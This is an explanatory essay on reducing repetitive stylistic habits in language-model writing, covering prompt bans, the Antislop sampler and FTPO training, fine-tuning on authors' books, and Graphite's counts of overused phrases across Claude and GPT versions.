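Unlike training, an instruction takes effect with the next answer, adds only a few words to each request, and is easy to withdraw if it causes trouble. Boggia's one-line version needed the fewest resources of the five methods and still removed about two thirds of the detected corrections. But somebody must first notice and describe the habit, and it returns wherever the instruction is missing, as the goblins did outside Codex. Bans on patterns during generation have the same limitation.

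Instructions can also work against each other. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains 256,000 model answers, each written with a randomly chosen principle in the system prompt. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that a principle of honesty, compared with one of helpfulness, raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34 percent and of "rather than" by 15 percent, but lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32 percent. Because the principles were assigned at random, the instruction probably caused these changes, though the models date from 2023.

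One way to be honest about a claim is to name a stronger one and decline it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In one comparison, such disclaimers made up 11 percent of the uses of "rather than" in Claude's first drafts and 23 percent after revision. The revision prompt included an instruction to adapt claims honestly in response to criticism. If a developer asks for both candour about limits and no needless contrasts, one request may weaken the other, and it would be hard to say which contrasts were needless.

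Instructions also need revision when the model changes. OpenAI's later guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct by default, and advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise". Its sample prompts no longer include the ban on contrastive framing. OpenAI may have reduced the habit in training, or it may only have shortened its advice. The guide doesn't report how often the model uses any wording of the contrast, so the ban's absence is not evidence that the habit has gone.

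## Antislop: training a model against a list of thousands of phrases

A system prompt can ban a dozen stock phrases, but a model may overuse thousands. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) tests software that automatically finds a model's overused words and phrases, blocks them while the model writes, and then trains the model to avoid them. "Slop" is a popular name for repetitive machine writing. After training against lists of up to 8,000 entries, one small model used the listed patterns 83 to 92 percent less often, with little loss on most tests. The paper gives much less evidence about what the model overused afterwards.

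### How the software builds the list

The software has a model write 2,000 stories from prompts collected on Reddit, counts every word and every sequence of two or three words, and computes each pattern's rate ratio. The human frequencies for words come from a public database of word counts, and those for sequences come from Reddit stories and old books in Project Gutenberg. Before counting sequences, the software removes very common words such as "her", "was" and "a", so "Her voice was barely a whisper" and "his voice, barely a whisper" both count as "voice barely whisper".

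In its stories, Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, used "shimmered" 2,882 times as often as human writers and "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. The ratio for the name "Elara" was 85,513, mainly because people hardly ever use it. One Mistral model produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

Many of these habits are common to models from different companies. Paech and colleagues compared 67 models and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of them. Other habits differ between model families, so the software makes a separate list for each model. In the published settings, a list of 2,000 entries has 1,000 words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences. Of these entries, 480 are patterns that never occur in the human texts.

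Automatic counting weakens the argument's second premise, that a fix acts only on patterns somebody has named. Nobody had to complain about "heart hammered ribs" for it to get onto the list. But the software can find only the kinds of pattern it counts. "It's not X, it's Y" consists mostly of common words, which the software removes, so Paech and colleagues had to write search patterns for that construction by hand. Using these patterns, the sampler eliminated every case they matched in another small model's output, though other wordings of the construction could have remained.

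The list also depends on genre. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 newer models on emails, social posts, essays and workplace chat. In all four genres, the median model used "delve", "tapestry" and several other notorious expressions no more often than people did. A list made from short stories might therefore not help much with office emails.

### Going back to where a phrase began

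The simplest way to block a word is to ban one of its tokens by reducing that token's probability to almost zero everywhere. If the model builds "catatonic" from the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token to block "catatonic" also blocks "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. With thousands of entries on the list, the model loses much of its ordinary vocabulary.

The Antislop sampler acts only after a complete banned pattern has appeared. Suppose the list contains "voice barely whisper" and the model has just written "Her voice was barely a whisper":

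1. The software recognizes the pattern and returns to its first token, "voice".
2. At that position, the model had given "voice" a probability of 60 percent, "hands" 10 percent and "eyes" 5 percent. The software multiplies the first figure by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At s = 0.4, the factor is 1/10,000, which leaves "voice" with 0.006 percent.
3. A filter called min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest one. If the fraction is a tenth, the threshold is now 1 percent, and "voice" drops out.
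4. The software draws again from the remaining tokens. It might pick "hands", and the model might continue with "Her hands were shaking."

The model can still use "voice" and "whisper" elsewhere. But it can no longer write harmless continuations such as "Her voice was hoarse" at this position, because the sampler changes the first word of the phrase.

A listed word can still appear when the model has no good alternative. The paper's example is an essay on tapestry weaving, with "tapestry" on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99 percent and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.05 percent. A ban strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.99 percent, still about 20 times as likely as "Mural". The min-p filter then removes "Mural", so the essay can be about tapestries. A ban strength of 0.4 would put "Tapestry" below "Mural" in this example. Yet in the paper's tests,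 that strength removed about 90 percent of listed patterns from ordinary stories and still allowed them when a prompt explicitly demanded them.

The sampler's main drawback is speed, because the model must rewrite text each time the software goes back. Output per second fell by 69 percent with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases and say that a version built into the software that runs the model would be faster. Still, the delay gave them a reason to train the model itself to avoid the patterns.

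### Training on one token at a time

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) turns the sampler's corrections into training examples. Each example consists of the text before a banned pattern, the rejected token that began the pattern, and several plausible alternatives, called the chosen tokens. In the paper's illustration, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The min-p filter supplies the alternatives, so no person has to rate anything.

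The method works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before software converts them into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher by 1, the token is e times as probable, or about 2.7 times. Training tries to lower a total called the loss:

L = L_pref + λ_T · L_target + λ_N · L_other

The first term rewards the model for ranking the chosen tokens above the rejected one:

L_pref = Σ w_c · log(1 + exp(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c, with Δ_c = y_c − y_r

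The sums run over the chosen tokens c. y_c and y_r are the logits of a chosen token and the rejected token, so Δ_c is the chosen token's lead, which is negative while it is behind. The margin m is the target lead. With the default m of 2, a chosen token reaches this target when it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the rejected one. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to between 0 and 1. It falls to zero as the lead approaches m, so training stops promoting tokens that are already far enough ahead.

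The other two terms hold the model close to its original state:

L_target = average of max(|y_j − y_j,ref| − τ, 0)² over the chosen and rejected tokens

L_other = average of (y_j − y_j,ref)² over the rest of the vocabulary

Here y_j is the current logit of token j, and y_j,ref is its logit in the original model. τ, set to 0.5, is how far the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can move without penalty. λ_T and λ_N set the strength of the two restraints and are 0.05 and 0.4 in the published settings. FTPO therefore lets the logits of a few tokens move fairly freely but penalizes any change in the others.

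Suppose "Elara" starts with a logit of 10 and "Nadia" with 8. Training could reach the margin by lowering "Elara" to 7 and raising "Nadia" to 9, which would take "Elara" from 7.4 times as probable as "Nadia" to 7.4 times less probable. In one test with the default settings, the logits of rejected tokens fell by an average of 3.93 and those of chosen tokens rose by 1.23, while the logits of other tokens fell by only 0.26.

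FTPO measures change in logits rather than probabilities, which must add up to one. When "Elara" loses probability, the other tokens gain some, even if their logits stay the same. A penalty based on KL divergence would count those gains as deviations and push unrelated logits to compensate.

DPO has no comparable restraint on unrelated tokens. When a training pair differs only in its final token, the DPO loss simplifies to

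−log σ(β · [(y_c − y_r) − (y_c,ref − y_r,ref)]), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This formula includes only two tokens, but training changes parameters that all tokens share. The pressure to widen the gap between the two also never quite stops. At the paper's setting of β = 0.1, more than half of the initial pressure remains after the chosen token's lead has grown by 10, a 22,000-fold change in relative probability. DPO also promotes only one alternative per example, whereas FTPO spreads the probability over several, which should make any one replacement less likely to become overused.

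FTPO's safeguards protect the quality of the model's writing. When Paech and colleagues raised the margin from 2 to 16, suppression rose to 98 percent, but the writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100 and the model began repeating single words. When they removed L_target, suppression was 95 percent and the writing score was 39.7. When they made L_target eight times as strong as usual, the score was 69.7, but suppression was only 56 percent.

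### What the suppression cost

Most of the experiments used Gemma-3-12B. Paech and colleagues used the same pairs of tokens to train adapters with FTPO and DPO, mainly on the last five layers of the model. They then had each version write 1,000 stories from new prompts. They also ran smaller experiments on Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B.

In the table, "Suppressed" is the fall in the combined frequency of all listed patterns. GPT-5 scored the writing, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored much longer stories of about 30,000 tokens. "Diversity" combines several measures of how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set to 100. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

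| Model and method | List | Suppressed (%) | Writing | Long stories | Diversity | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | – | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8 | 59.0 |
| Gemma, FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0 | 56.5 |
| Gemma, FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9 | 59.2 |
| Gemma, DPO | 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7 | 54.1 |
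| Gemma, DPO | 4,000 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1 | 54.9 |
| Gemma, DPO | 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4 | 57.1 |
| Mistral, original | – | 0 | 72.9 | 56.0 | 100 | 90.0 | 81.2 |
| Mistral, FTPO | 1,000 | 89.5 | 74.6 | 58.4 | 102 | 89.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, original | – | 0 | 64.3 | 36.8 | 100 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Llama, FTPO | 1,000 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 35.6 | 100 | 92.3 | 79.9 |

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern from Gemma's stories, and the writing score was slightly higher than the original model's. Token banning did by far the most damage. When it was used on 8,000 patterns, the writing score fell to 28, and the stories contained misspellings and incoherent passages. The paper reports mathematics and knowledge scores only for the trained models.

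FTPO did better than DPO on every measure at every list size. However, the comparison somewhat overstates how much writing quality DPO loses. Training continued until the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 85 percent of examples, but in a separate test DPO's writing began to deteriorate sharply at about 40 percent. A developer would probably stop earlier or choose a different β. With a list of 1,000 patterns and β at 1.0, DPO lowered writing quality by less than 1 percent and still achieved 74.7 percent suppression. FTPO reached 94.4 percent with a similar loss of quality.

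With the 2,000-pattern list, FTPO lowered Gemma's score by three points on the knowledge test and almost four on long stories. With 8,000 patterns, neither score fell. Training on the longer list reduced the banned patterns less, so it may also have disturbed the model less. The difference may also be due to chance variation between training runs, since the paper gives only one result for each list size.

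A model can still overuse some phrases after 92 percent suppression, because the percentage combines all uses of all listed patterns and doesn't show whether any particular one has reached the human rate. If "heart hammered ribs" became 90 percent rarer, it would still be about 119 times as frequent as in human stories. The same reduction would bring a phrase that began at six times the human rate below that rate.

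The writing scores don't measure whether readers would notice an improvement. GPT-5 judged each story on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition and overall quality. It saw one story at a time, so, like human raters of single answers, it couldn't notice phrases that recur across stories. The scores are useful for detecting damage to the writing, but Paech and colleagues leave a test with human readers to future work.

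### Searching again after suppression

A model trained against one list could develop new habits that the list doesn't contain. According to comments in the published settings, the software can look for these by writing new stories under the ban, counting again and adding newly overused patterns to the list. Two rounds are enough to catch most slop, according to the same comments.

The paper doesn't report what a second search found. The published settings for Gemma's 2,000-pattern list add no words or sequences after the first round, so the program could run a second count without extending the list. All the suppression rates cover only patterns already on the list.

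Paech and colleagues made new lists of the 200 most overused patterns for a range of models, including a Gemma trained with FTPO, and similar lists for human authors. The trained Gemma's list resembled the human lists more closely than any other model's did. If training had only replaced some clichés common to models with others, its list would probably have stayed closer to the other models' lists. But the comparison considered only the order of the patterns, not how overused each one was, so the trained model could still heavily overuse new patterns that are unusual for a model.

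Roongta and colleagues measured vocabulary diversity in their 18 models, and every model scored higher than the human comparison texts in all four kinds of writing. Those texts included tweets and office emails, which may have a plainer vocabulary than a chatbot's answers. A model can also score high on vocabulary diversity while repeating the same phrases.

A developer could repeat the search and the training until no listed pattern exceeded twice the human rate. If that worked, it would be evidence against the strong reading of the argument, at least for words and short phrases. The paper's tools allow this experiment, but its published results cover only one list.

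### What later studies found

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, an independent study from November 2026, included a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without FTPO training. Each version wrote about 200 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. The probability that two randomly chosen characters had the same name was 9.1 percent in the original model's stories and 4.4 percent in the trained model's.

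The original model's most common character names were Tiber (68 characters), Elara (42) and Elias (20). After training, Elara dropped out of the top three, which became Tiber (47), Elias (18) and Flora (15). The study concludes that FTPO suppressed the listed names while new ones became more common. These counts support the claim about suppression better than the claim about new names. Tiber was already the most common name before training, and Flora could have been just as common then, since 15 uses would not have put it in the original's top three.

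Training also halved the concentration of the most common sentence openings in English, but it did not change the most common opening in Spanish. This would be expected if the list came from English stories, as it did in the original paper.

A simpler method in the same study gives clearer evidence of substitution. The researchers gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Averaged over 19 models, matches between previously common names fell from 7.0 to 0.2 percent of random pairs, while matches between other names rose from 0.2 to 1.4 percent. Gemma, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The researchers call this the balloon effect. Total matches still fell by more than three quarters, so the averages don't support the study's claim that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones. Another drawback of the ban was that the share of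 characters in English stories with a name found in the American civil registry fell from 52 to 20 percent.

The study's own method replaces a fixed list with a running count of the names used in earlier stories. A model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names. Software rejects any set containing a name that has become too common, if another set is available. This lowered the probability of a match from 7.3 to 0.4 percent, though asking for five sets without counting already lowered it to 0.8 percent. The count catches newly overused names before anybody notices them, but it covers only names, and somebody still has to decide what kind of pattern to count. The procedure also uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing.

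Paech also used FTPO to reduce how often models repeat a passage until they run out of space. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that these loops fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent of answers in an early version of the company's own small model, and from 22.9 to 1 percent in Qwen3.5-4B. This shows that the method can work on problems other than clichés, though it isn't an independent replication.

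The loop experiments also suggest that FTPO has limits that did not show up in the first paper. In *Antislop*, the chosen tokens could win in nearly all examples with little damage to the model. Liquid AI usually stopped training when they won in 35 percent of examples, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even after a successful first round, other tokens could start loops elsewhere, and a second round of searching and training reduced these further. This supports the premise that removing one fault can expose another, but also shows that repeated searches can catch some of the new faults.

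These experiments did not test FTPO on a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The largest model tested was Llama-3.3-70B. It was also the most easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its final layer, which produces the logits, and achieved 66 percent suppression. One model is too few to show that larger models resist the method. FTPO requires access to a model's parameters, so only OpenAI could try it on GPT-6 Astra and only Anthropic could try it on Claude Opus 5.5.

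## Fine-tuning on an author's books: replacing the whole style

The Antislop method needs a software-compiled list of unwanted patterns. A developer can instead train a model on examples of the desired style, which changes many habits at once, including ones nobody has listed. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a test of this approach using the works of 30 living authors. Readers preferred the models' imitations to those written by trained writers, and an AI detector flagged only one of the 30 texts. But each model wrote just one short literary excerpt in one voice, which is a much easier job than a chatbot's.

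### How examples act on every habit

For a given passage, let p_j be how often token j comes next in the author's writing, and q_j the probability that the model gives it. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average loss

L = −Σ p_j log q_j = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the author's own choices, doesn't depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the author's. Ideally, then, the fine-tuned model would use every word and punctuation mark at the author's rate, whereas a simple penalty on em dashes doesn't include a target rate.

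At each position, training lowers a token's logit, on average, in proportion to q_j − p_j, where q_j is the probability the model gives the token and p_j is how often the author uses it there. If the model gives an em dash a probability of 8 percent where the author uses one 3 percent of the time, the difference is 0.05 and training lowers the logit. If the author uses one 12 percent of the time, training raises it. Training therefore moves the model toward the author's rate without anyone having to decide beforehand which habits are faults.

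The method has two weak points. First, how strongly training pushes against a tic depends on the difference between the model's rate and the author's, which can be tiny even when the ratio is high. Suppose a model uses a phrase in 0.02 percent of the possible places and the author uses it in 0.0002 percent. The model uses it 100 times as often, but the difference is so small that training may hardly affect the phrase.

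Second, the examples contain only the author's passages. After "her heart hammered against her", a model might give "ribs" a probability of 90 percent. If that phrase never occurs in the author's books, no example corrects the probability directly. FTPO avoids this problem because its examples come from the model's own output.

### The writers, the models and the judges

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Junot Díaz, and recruited 28 writers to imitate them. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that 27 of the writers had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts in writing. Three writers imitated each author, each writing up to 450 words. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage to recreate.

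In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the books of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarized each passage. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the original passages. They left the passage used in the test out of the training data. Each copy wrote one excerpt.

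The median cost of fine-tuning a model on an author's books and generating 100,000 words was $81, excluding editing. Fine-tuning worked about as well for authors with few books as for prolific ones.

The 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated readers from an online panel. Each judge saw a human text and a machine text without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better-written one. To judge style, they also read the author's real passage and picked the closer imitation. The table shows the percentage of times judges chose the machine text.

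| Machine text | Experts, style | Experts, quality | Readers, style | Readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32.0 | 19.3 | 52.5 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 38.0 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 16.7 | 19.3 | 45.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 57.8 | 80.3 | 69.9 |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference for human writing. The two GPT-4o rows give the fairest comparison, although the first covers all 50 authors and the last only 30. General readers had already preferred GPT-4o's prompted prose to the writers' work.

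The paper's headline figures overstate the preferences. On style, the experts chose the fine-tuned text 74% of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as the human text. The paper describes this as an eightfold preference, based on an odds ratio of 8.16. But its regression enters every choice twice, once for the text a judge picked and once for the other, so the odds ratio is the square of the actual odds.

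Their preference on quality was slight, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 52 to 64 percent. The interval accounts for differences between judges but not for chance variation in the one text each model produced, so it is probably too narrow.

The fine-tuned models also had some advantages. They had trained on whole books, while the writers' instructions contained 20 passages. Before the judging, an ordinary GPT-4o corrected grammar, awkward wording and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned texts. In rare cases, the researchers also generated a new text because the first had copied the author or left out part of the summary.

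### What the detector measured

Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted texts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The 3 percent is one text out of 30, so the true rate could be as high as about 17 percent, but chance can't explain the drop.

Pangram is a classifier trained on human and machine writing that scores each text from 0 to 1. Any pattern that distinguishes the two kinds of writing can affect the score, including sentence rhythm and combinations of common words, so it can detect broad statistical differences that no list of phrases would cover.

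A text can get a low score without matching human writing in every respect, because the score only measures how closely the text resembles the machine writing the detector learned from. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' texts but only 9.2 percent of the base models'. Since machines wrote both sets, Pangram seems to respond mainly to the style that post-training adds.

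Yet the base models' texts still differed from the human continuations. On average, they shared shorter word sequences with a large collection of pre-2023 text. The models trained on books may likewise have lost the chatbot style without fully matching their authors, and a classifier that tells models apart might still recognize them. Tests of detectors on such imitations are fairly new. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) presents its collection, which includes imitations of Jane Austen and Mark Twain, as the first benchmark for personalized machine text.

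Anand and colleagues also found signs that much of the chatbot style has a common source inside a model. They calculated the average difference between the activations of a post-trained model and its base version, then removed that one component while the post-trained model wrote. The share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of 11 models, but by less than six points in two others. If many tics share a source, a developer could reduce them together without knowing what they are.

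### Clichés explain only part of the change

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for features that might explain why experts disliked the texts that Pangram flagged. They measured cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 proposed the clichés, and the researchers kept those that two of them independently accepted. Across 330 human and machine texts, cliché density correlated with Pangram's score at 0.60.

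In the prompting condition, cliché density accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between a high Pangram score and rejection by the experts. Adding two other features raised the share to 25.4 percent. Removing only the clichés would therefore probably have left most of what the experts disliked.

Some of their complaints would be hard to turn into a list. Two experts objected when GPT-4o, imitating Tony Tulathimutte, compared a few uneventful weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. The comparison isn't a stock phrase, so a count of overused words would not find it.

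After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for only 1.3 percent of the link, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning eliminates the detectable quirks that had put experts off. The data can't support such a broad claim. Nearly all prompted texts scored close to 1 and nearly all human texts close to 0, so the score showed little more than whether a person or a model had written the text. The analysis can therefore hardly separate a dislike of detectable quirks from a dislike of anything else the machine texts had in common. Only one fine-tuned text was flagged, which left too little variation to analyse after fine-tuning.

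### The author's habits in place of the model's

Fine-tuning on an author's books doesn't ban any pattern. When imitating Junot Díaz, the fine-tuned model wrote that the narrator had cheated "not with one, not two, but fifty" women, straight after an em dash. Chatbots are notorious for both em dashes and "not X, but Y". Díaz's original passage builds up to the same number in a similar way. A ban on "not X, but Y" would have removed the model's line, which one expert quoted as an example of Díaz's colourful style.

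The drawback is that the model also picks up the author's habits. Readers may enjoy them in a novel, but a chatbot that answered every question in Díaz's voice would soon become known for them. Training one model on many authors might dilute each author's habits, but Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate model for each.

The study also can't show whether the fine-tuned models overuse anything, because each wrote only one excerpt for the comparison. A model that put the same image into every story could have gotten the same results.

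### From an imitator to an assistant

A general assistant has to explain, summarize, write code and decline some requests. None of the 30 models had to do any of this, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report tests of the models' other abilities. They say they added the correction step because fine-tuning sometimes led to ungrammatical or inconsistent text.

The new style might not appear in ordinary answers, because every training example began with a request to imitate a named author. In the goblin experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a habit that small models learned in a special role hardly spread to other prompts. A developer who wanted the style everywhere would probably have to use ordinary requests in the training examples.

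Replacing a model's whole style requires examples of good answers to the questions users ask, and novels don't contain these for practical subjects such as spreadsheets. Writers would have to produce or edit thousands of answers across many subjects, and the model would also learn any habits those writers shared. Boggia nearly eliminated one construction from a small model by training it on 797 plain answers, but did not measure the rest of its style.

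Training on books can also make a model more likely to reproduce them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning increased verbatim recall of copyrighted books in GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little copying in their 30 texts, but they had already replaced any that repeated the original passage.

### Whether later preference training would restore the old style

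Developers usually do preference training after supervised fine-tuning, so a new style would have to survive that later training. The nearest evidence comes from *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which compares stories from successive training stages of two open models, Zephyr and OLMo-2. A base model from the other family measured how surprising each token was. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr's stories were 24.9 percent less surprising than its base version's. After DPO, a form of preference training, they were 24.0 percent less surprising than the base version's. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2 and 7.0 percent.

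DPO thus left most of the earlier change in place. But the stories came from only ten prompts, and the change was towards predictable prose, which preference training may favour anyway. DPO might undo more of the change if it were towards a literary style that raters found difficult.

The reweighting formula suggests that the old habits would partly return during preference training. If training on good examples had first reduced a word from 1 to 0.1 percent of answers, the bonus that raised it to 17 percent in the earlier example would raise it to only about 2 percent. The word would be much rarer than without the style training, but still about twice as common as it was originally.

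The outcome depends on who rates the texts. General readers preferred the quality of the prompted machine texts to that of trained writers' work in 57 percent of cases, so their choices would reward the chatbot style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that an earlier panel of 131 such readers mostly explained their choices by citing flow, organization and clarity, while experts discussed voice, imagery and syntax. However, general readers also liked the fine-tuned texts, and nobody asked them to choose between a prompted text and a fine-tuned one.

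A developer could train the style last so that preference training can't undo it. But the style training might then weaken what the model learned from preference training, such as when to refuse a request, so the developer would have to test those abilities again.

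## Graphite's count of AI tells: what remains when the famous ones fade

The book experiment used one excerpt per model, which is too little text to reveal an overused phrase. The marketing company Graphite had ten models write roughly 10,000 articles each and searched them for everything the models overuse. It applied the same method to successive versions of Claude and GPT, so readers can see from its figures whether new habits replace the old ones.

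### How the count works

Graphite started with 10,000 articles that people had published before ChatGPT's release. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then wrote their own versions, 90,000 in total. According to Punto Informatico, the models received only summaries of the originals, so they couldn't copy the wording. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six days after Graphite published the first results, and Druck then added it as a tenth model, in a comparison of 9,974 topics. Franzen reports that every model received the same fixed prompt, which didn't ask it to imitate people or to avoid known habits.

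Druck searched for single words, phrases of two or three words, and "frames", which are patterns with gaps of up to three words, such as "why _ matters". A tell has to be common as well as reach twice the human rate. In the published comparison, a word or phrase has to occur in at least 250 articles by one model or by people, and a frame in at least 120.

With these minimums, few patterns can get onto the list by chance alone. Suppose a model and the human writers use a phrase equally often, and it occurs in 250 of the model's articles. It would usually occur in between 220 and 280 of the human articles, but the ratio would reach two only if that number were about 125. Chance matters more for a phrase whose true ratio is close to two. It might pass in one set of articles and fail in the next, so some tells will join or drop off the list between versions even though the model's habits have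 hardly changed.

Opus 5.5 had 2,548 tells. Compared with people, it used "dependable" 23 times as often, "what comes next" 24 times as often and "this matters" 116 times as often. Inc. Russia gives higher ratios for "matters because" (146) and "especially valuable" (136), and lists phrases that never occur in the human articles, including "taken together these" and "this guide walks".

### Comparing whole vocabularies

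A list of tells leaves out every word that a model uses only slightly too often or too rarely. Druck therefore also measured how far each model's overall choice of words was from that of the human writers. Clubic identifies the measure as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P holds the share of each word in the human text and Q its share in the model's text, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

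M is the average of the two vocabularies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also serves as the penalty in preference training. Comparing each text with the average avoids the infinite values that a direct comparison could produce when a word appears in only one text.

Take a language with only two words, "show" and "demonstrate". People use them 80 and 20 percent of the time, and a model uses them 60 and 40 percent of the time. M is then 70 and 30 percent. With logarithms to base 2,

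KL(P ‖ M) = 0.8 · log₂(0.8 / 0.7) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2 / 0.3) ≈ 0.037

KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.6 · log₂(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.033

and the divergence is their average, 0.035. It would be 0 if the model used both words at the human rates, and 1 if the two texts had no word in common.

Opus 5 scored 0.064 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, a fall of 19 percent. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores would be easier to judge next to the score for a second set of human articles on the same topics, which wouldn't be zero either.

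Common words affect the divergence far more than conspicuous ones. If "the" makes up 6 percent of the human text and 5 percent of the model's, it adds about 0.00033 to it. If people use "dependable" 10 times per million words and the model uses it 23 times as often, that word adds only about 0.00009. The measure also ignores word order, so "this matters" counts as one "this" and one "matters", both ordinary words. A model can therefore move much closer to human vocabulary while keeping nearly all its tells, and Opus 5.5 had only 4 percent fewer tells than Opus 5.

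### Mannered prose

Some habits have no fixed wording that a program could count. Anthropic uses the term "mannered prose" for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements, such as calling a budget "the quiet river beneath the company" without saying how large it is. For 1,000 of the topics, Claude Opus 5 scored every article from 0 to 100 for mannered prose without knowing who had written it. Human articles averaged 6.65, GPT-6 Astra's 7.91, Opus 5.5's 10.57 and Opus 5's 16.75.

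Opus 5 scored its own articles worse than the other models' articles, although a model may be lenient when it judges its own prose. Because Opus 5 was the only judge, the exact figures depend on what it classifies as a flourish. A panel of human readers might rank the models in the same order but find much larger or smaller gaps.

In the first study, Druck found that Claude's score rose by 19 percent between Opus 4 and Opus 5, which implies a score of about 14 for Opus 4. The habit grew over several versions, then fell below its old level in a single release. Anthropic had named the problem before Opus 5.5 came out, since the first study uses the company's term, but Graphite couldn't tell whether Anthropic had trained the model against it. Druck told Franzen that asking a model to avoid mannered prose works well in his own writing. Like OpenAI's ban on unprompted contrasts, this request can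 cover wordings that nobody has listed.

### How many tells survive a new version

The nine models in the first study had nearly 13,000 different tells between them. Newer versions have since replaced some of those models. Graphite's published counts for individual models go no higher than about 3,750.

| Text | Tells | Divergence | Mannered prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3,746 | – | about 14 |
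| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,059 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,666 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,548 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | slightly under 3,700 | 0.101 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 3,700 | 0.109 | 7.91 |
| People | – | 0 | 6.65 |

Which model writes most like people depends on the measure. Astra uses barely more flourishes than human writers, but its vocabulary is about twice as far from theirs as Opus 5.5's is.

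Each company's models have their own habits, and 65 percent of the 13,000 tells occur in only one model family. GPT-6 Astra tends to use corrections such as "not simply", Claude Opus 5 tends to use superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to use formal transitions such as "furthermore". Gemini also uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often as people do.

Habits also change between models in the same family. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Claude Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often.

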